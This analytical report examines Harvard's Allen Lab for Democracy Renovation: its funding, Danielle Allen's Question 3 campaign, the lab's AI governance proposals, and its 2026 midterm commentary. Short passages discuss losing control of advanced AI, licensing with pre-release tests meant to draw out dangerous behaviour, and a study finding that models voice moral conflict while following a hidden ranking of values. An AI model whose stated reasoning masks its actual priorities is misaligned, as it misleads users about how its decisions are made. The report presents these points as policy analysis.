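There is no clear evidence yet that the state has acted on any of the 17 recommendations. The state was already reviewing the law in June 2026, according to The Amherst Indy's *Frustrations Surface at State Review of Open Meeting Law* (2026), two months before the lab published its brief, so it would be hard to credit any later change to the lab alone.

### Funding and Harvard Impact Labs

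The survey and the policy brief both acknowledge support from the Galaxy Gives Foundation, but neither lists another outside funder or gives an amount. Searches found no published budget for the lab, so it is unclear how much of its work depends on Galaxy Gives.

The lab calls itself "an impact lab" but is separate from Harvard Impact Labs, a university-wide program that Allen co-directs. The program began in spring 2025, about two years after the Allen Lab, and helps professors in any field work with governments, nonprofits and companies on social problems. In September 2026 it chose eight professors from seven schools for a nine-month fellowship, with training and $25,000 each to develop their projects (Harvard Impact Labs, 2026). It also offers start-up funding for labs and supports public service leaves.

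### Partners In Democracy and Question 3

Allen also campaigns for political reform outside Harvard. A 2024 biography lists her as president of her nonprofit, Partners In Democracy. The nonprofit differs legally and practically from a university lab, but it and the Allen Lab have shared ideas, including the framework behind the Massachusetts survey.

Allen's largest recent campaign was for Question 3 on the November 2026 Massachusetts ballot. The proposal began as a petition in her name, which the state sent to the Legislature that January with 79,032 additional signatures. She was convening chair of the Coalition for Healthy Democracy, which supported the proposal.

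Question 3 would have ended party primaries for state and congressional offices. According to Winchester News' *Massachusetts sets record-tying nine-question ballot for Nov. 3* (2026), all candidates would have run in a single primary, and the top two would have gone on to the November election even if they belonged to the same party. Presidential primaries would not have changed.

Supporters pointed to the lack of competition in the state. IVN's *Poll* reported that only one candidate ran in 59 percent of legislative races in 2026. Allen argued that the current system also sidelines voters who belong to no party, about 65 percent of the electorate, because they must choose one party's ballot and lose their say in the other party's races. This second argument is stronger, because a new kind of primary cannot create a contest where only one person wants to run, although it might persuade more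 people to try.

Opponents, who included leaders of both main parties and some progressives, feared that rich candidates would crowd out grassroots ones. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Odd bedfellows*, the Yes on 3 campaign replied that candidates with large fundraising advantages had won more often in California and Washington before those states adopted all-party primaries. Supporters also came from both parties, including former governor Deval Patrick, a Democrat, and a former chair of the state Republican Party.

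IVN had reported a poll with 51 percent in favor of Question 3, but 61 percent of votes went against it, according to Ruiz-Macias (2026), in *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*. Massachusetts voters approved other political reforms on the same day, with more than 86 percent voting to open the records of the Legislature and the governor's office to the public and more than 56 percent approving voter registration on Election Day.

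## What the lab says about governing AI

AI falls under the lab's Technology and Democracy workstream, which covers how a democracy should govern AI and how it can use AI in governing. The lab's *Technology & Democracy* page lists four aims: developing technology policies that support democracy, improving government with new technology, spreading professional norms that respect "human pluralism", and training experts who understand both ethics and engineering. The Massachusetts project is the lab's largest effort on using technology in government. The lab has also followed Engaged California, the country's first state-run program of public deliberation, which a new state law is meant to keep going.

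The lab does not seem to do technical safety research. None of the work it lists is about training models to behave as intended, finding out what happens inside them or containing models that resist control. The closest work is a study of how four models handle moral dilemmas. Some people in its network discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, but mainly as something the public should help decide. Aviv Ovadya, for example, argued in the Journal of Democracy in 2023 that the world needs new democratic processes, some of them global, to deal with problems including alignment.

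### The case against autonomous general intelligence

Two years before the lab existed, Allen and six co-authors argued against the goal of building autonomous machines that match and then surpass people. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) call what the leading companies were really doing "actually existing AI", by analogy with "actually existing socialism". The co-authors included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Michael Jordan and Glen Weyl. Three of the seven had Microsoft affiliations, and the essay's most extreme example is Microsoft's own investment.

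They found that the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI lab commit the labs to building machines that compete with humans and don't depend on them. They think these two aims lead to centralization. If a system counts as intelligent because it works without people, its developers have a reason to spend as much as possible on the machine and involve few people. They say Microsoft invested $1 billion in developing GPT-3 through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They calculate that the Soviet Union's state planning agency had roughly the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975.

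They argue on economic grounds that human-level performance is a bad target. A tool that is much worse or much better than people at a task is not a close substitute for them, so improving it does workers little harm. Near human level, a small improvement can let a tool replace many workers without raising output much. They prefer projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at that task, and the results help medical researchers do their own work.

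As evidence, they cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the rise in US wage inequality since the 1970s. But they say this automation did not rely on the tools people now call AI. AI could therefore affect wages differently.

#### The technical doubts

Siddarth and colleagues also doubted that general intelligence was a sensible goal. In theory, one computer can do anything another can if it has unlimited time, but they argued that in limited time, different designs are far better at different tasks. They saw human intelligence as mostly social, since people solve problems with language, institutions and knowledge that others have built up. A capable machine should therefore do better by communicating with people and other machines than by working alone.

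The doubt about generality has held up poorly. By late 2026, general-purpose models could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. A specialized system may still be more efficient at a given task, but generality has clearly not been a dead end. The point about social intelligence holds up better, because these models learn from vast amounts of human writing and often work in teams. But that explains where their ability comes from and doesn't show that they need much human help to use it.

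Acemoglu now accepts that progress has been fast. In his World Bank presentation *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), he described a "breakneck pace of developments" and cited a study in which programmers with an AI assistant worked up to 56 percent faster. He still called the overall results on productivity mixed.

#### The claim about power

The essay's claim about concentrated power does not depend on those doubts. General-purpose AI works, so a few companies control something that much of the economy may come to depend on. That makes the question of who directs those companies more urgent than if the technology had failed and they had only wasted a lot of money.

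The comparison with central planning is less convincing. Siddarth and colleagues rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit everyone, and recall that planners failed because they couldn't see local conditions. But Soviet planners tried to decide what factories made, whereas a company that sells access to a model doesn't decide what its customers make with it. The company controls who gets access, at what price and with what limits, so a closer comparison might be a private monopoly over a public utility.

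Their alternative, plurality, would mean many kinds of technology that complement people, let them help set goals and build on one another. They trace this approach to Douglas Engelbart, whose 1968 demonstration introduced the computer mouse and on-screen windows, and to the projects that led to the internet. Their most ambitious current example is Taiwan, where they say more than half of the country's 24 million people had used government platforms to discuss policy. They also want companies to pay for data and to report how their products affect the distribution of power. They concede that they have no measure of how much good these approaches do together, so their case for moving investment toward plurality rests on individual successes.

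Allen returned to the subject with Weyl in the January 2024 Journal of Democracy. According to an abstract on the lab's website, they warned of "collapse", in which large-scale deception undermines democracy, and "singularity". They seem to use "singularity" for a concentration of public or private power that voters cannot hold to account, while other writers use it for the moment when AI exceeds human understanding.

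### A plan for governing AI

The lab's fullest plan, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), appeared the same month. It reviewed the rules in China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that each had extended its existing approach to governing. Democracies protected privacy and freedom from discrimination but paid little attention to people's right to help steer their society. The paper argues that the rules mostly reacted to harm, and that governments should also decide what they want technology for. It proposes human flourishing as the goal and takes the conditions for it from Allen's power-sharing liberalism.

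They distinguish two kinds of risk with the example of software that helps judges decide on bail. If developers train it on data that reflects racial bias, it may reproduce the bias, which is a "capabilities risk". If judges hand over more and more of their decisions to it, the public may stop seeing the courts as legitimate. This "interaction risk" could arise even with unbiased software, so fixing the software would not be enough. A regulator would also have to know how courts work.

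This distinction is behind much of their criticism of the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. They thought the Act neglected harm from producing AI, including bad working conditions and climate damage, and failed to ban some dangerous uses of facial recognition. They also saw no strategy in it for new dangers that might appear as models became more powerful. They criticized President Biden's 2023 executive order for overlooking risks to democracy and political stability.

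The plan sets six tasks for governments:

- **Reduce harm** from making AI as well as from using it. Existing agencies would hire people who understand AI and ethics, and an industry board could certify low-risk apps, subject to audits.
- **Watch for new capabilities** and keep people in control of them.
- **Block bad actors** with security testing, ways to identify fake content and cooperation between countries.
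- **Steer toward public goods**, with public money for research that companies won't pay for.
- **Build up expertise**. Universities with many science and engineering graduates would expect them to do national service at some point in their careers.
- **Strengthen democracy itself** with civic education, new digital tools, ranked-choice voting and nonpartisan primaries. (Massachusetts voters rejected a version of the last of these in November 2026.)

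Allen and colleagues want a U.S. AI regulator to coordinate existing agencies. In one place they call for a free-standing body, and in another they give the job to the Department of Commerce. Internationally, they propose an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its members would pledge not to be the first to use generative AI against civilians or digital infrastructure, and not to allow unregulated open-source releases. They also suggest putting members of the public on AI companies' boards, or having citizens' assemblies help with decisions.

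#### How licensing would work

Under the second task, a company that wanted to train a model it expected to have new abilities in biology, for example, would first need a license from the regulator. To keep the license, it would have to meet standards for security and for testing the model during training. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security could run their own tests on publicly owned computers, so they would not have to rely on the company. Testers would try to draw out dangerous behavior. The company could release the model only if it met the regulator's criteria.

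It is hard to decide which models need a license. The proposal covers research on models that developers expect to have new capabilities, but the most worrying capabilities may be unexpected. Biden's order required companies with more than a certain amount of computing power to report to the Commerce Department. That rule avoids having to predict capabilities but could miss a small, efficient model. The plan also leaves open which test results should stop a release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement that Allen and colleagues hoped to build on.

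The plan may also work against the aim of spreading power. Large companies can afford licensing more easily than small ones, and limits on open-source models would leave more people dependent on companies with closed models. Microsoft helped fund the research, along with the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation and the accounting firm EY. There is no sign that their funding shaped the proposals, but such rules could suit a company of Microsoft's size.

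A later version, with Omoaholo Omoakhalen as a seventh author, came out in the journal *AI and Ethics* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025). Rob Reich, who works on the ethics of technology at Stanford, commented on the plan at one of the network's workshops. The Ash Center's video of the session, *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, has no transcript.

### Present harms and loss of control

Allen and colleagues argue that existing agencies can deal with AI's present harms, such as bias, while a new body watches for dangerous capabilities. People who work on AI governance often disagree about whether to concentrate on present harms or possible catastrophes, but Allen and colleagues consider this a false choice because different institutions can handle each.

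That is sensible, since a government can enforce discrimination law and test new models at the same time. But it doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget, or what to do when the two goals conflict, as they do with open-source models, which spread power but also make misuse easier. Here the authors put safety first. It is a little surprising that they also want to license the labs, because they write that people who predict extreme risks have "taken cues from science fiction" and describe the catastrophes these people prioritize as unlikely.

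For someone whose main fear is losing control of advanced AI, the plan has a technical gap. Public officials would judge each model, but they could approve a dangerous one if their tests missed the danger. More participation would not improve the tests, although independent testers would have no financial reason to overlook a problem.

The lab's best answer to how AI should be governed may come from *How AI Fails Us*, which argues that a system pursuing an ambitious goal by itself tends to over-optimize whatever it measures. The paper notes that the companies pursuing powerful autonomous systems also name such systems as the greatest long-term danger. It proposes building limited systems that stay closely tied to people and institutions. It considers work on safety and ethics useful but unable to fix the basic problem, much as "diversifying the aristocracy" would not have made pre-revolutionary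 France just.

*AGI and Democracy*, a policy brief from the Allen Lab, likewise asks whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence at all. If countries agreed to stop, and could enforce the agreement, they would avoid the problem of controlling such a system. Licensing is a much weaker measure because it lets companies continue under supervision.

### Public AI, Section 230 and the economy

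The lab has also published shorter guides to two policy debates. One is about public AI, meaning models, computing power or data that are provided or controlled for the public. The lab presents it as a possible counterweight to concentrated corporate power. The publicly owned computers in the licensing plan would be a modest form of public AI. They would let the government check private models but not, by themselves, give the public another model to use.

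The other guide introduces proposals to reform Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Allison Stanger testified about the law to a House subcommittee in 2024, and in an article for the Journal of Free Speech Law she blames it for damaging the First Amendment. The law matters for AI partly because it is much less clear that it would protect a company from liability for what its own chatbot writes.

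In 2024 the lab held a conference on the political economy of AI, which covered the incentives behind AI development and how to steer it toward the public interest. The lab then published a collection of essays. In a 2026 commentary, Charlie Covit, a Harvard College researcher at the lab, argued that an economy could produce abundance and still undermine democracy if it took away people's purpose and dignity.

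Allen and colleagues make a related argument in their plan, that people should keep a place in production because work gives them power as well as income. This is a reason to doubt that governments could make up for mass automation just by sending people money, since the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the payments. The argument is weaker against proposals to give citizens shares in AI companies, since shares could come with votes.

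### How AI models handle moral dilemmas

*Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025), the lab's main study of AI models themselves, proposes judging a model's "ethical-moral intelligence" by its expertise, sensitivity, coherence and transparency. Its experiment tested sensitivity by giving versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek dilemmas from moral psychology, including a "tragic trade-off", and comparing their answers with people's.

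According to the Ash Center, the models' responses expressed conflict about hard choices, but the choices they made were sweeping and decisive. The title refers to this mismatch. The researchers concluded that the models imitate human moral concern while following a hidden ranking of values. In a summary of the study, the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics suggested that the ranking may resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm.

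A decisive answer can still be sincere, just as a judge can agonize over a case and still give a clear ruling. The more useful warning is that users may take a model's expressions of doubt as a sign that it has weighed both sides. Applying the results to current models would be risky. The working paper came out in December 2025, so the versions it tested are at least a year old, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger ones since. The experiment also leaves three of the four dimensions largely untested.

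### The 2026 midterms

The lab published two commentaries around the November 2026 elections. The first was Hillary Lehr's report on how campaigns and voters were using AI. The second, *What the 2026 Midterm Results Mean for Technology Policy*, drew on local ballot measures and the proposals of newly elected officials.

Data centers were prominent in both. Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures to restrict them, according to *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026), published by the news site Truthout. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could act. The exemption is projected to cost close to $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

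These votes are an example of the public power over technology that the lab wants. A town can refuse a building or demand more tax from its owner, but it has little say over how a company trains or tests the models that run inside. Voters seem to want that oversight too. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), an essay on network member Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy.

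### Evidence of influence

The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation says it has helped make democracy a central consideration in debates over AI. It has had access to people who shape policy. Besides Stanger's testimony, its research network sent memos on national AI priorities to the White House science office, and the lab contributed to a Packard Foundation report on AI and democracy. The testimony and memos don't show that anyone changed a policy as a result.

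Biden's executive order included several measures that Allen and her colleagues support, such as a council to coordinate agencies and a role for the Department of Energy in testing models. They published their plan after the order and do not claim credit for those measures.
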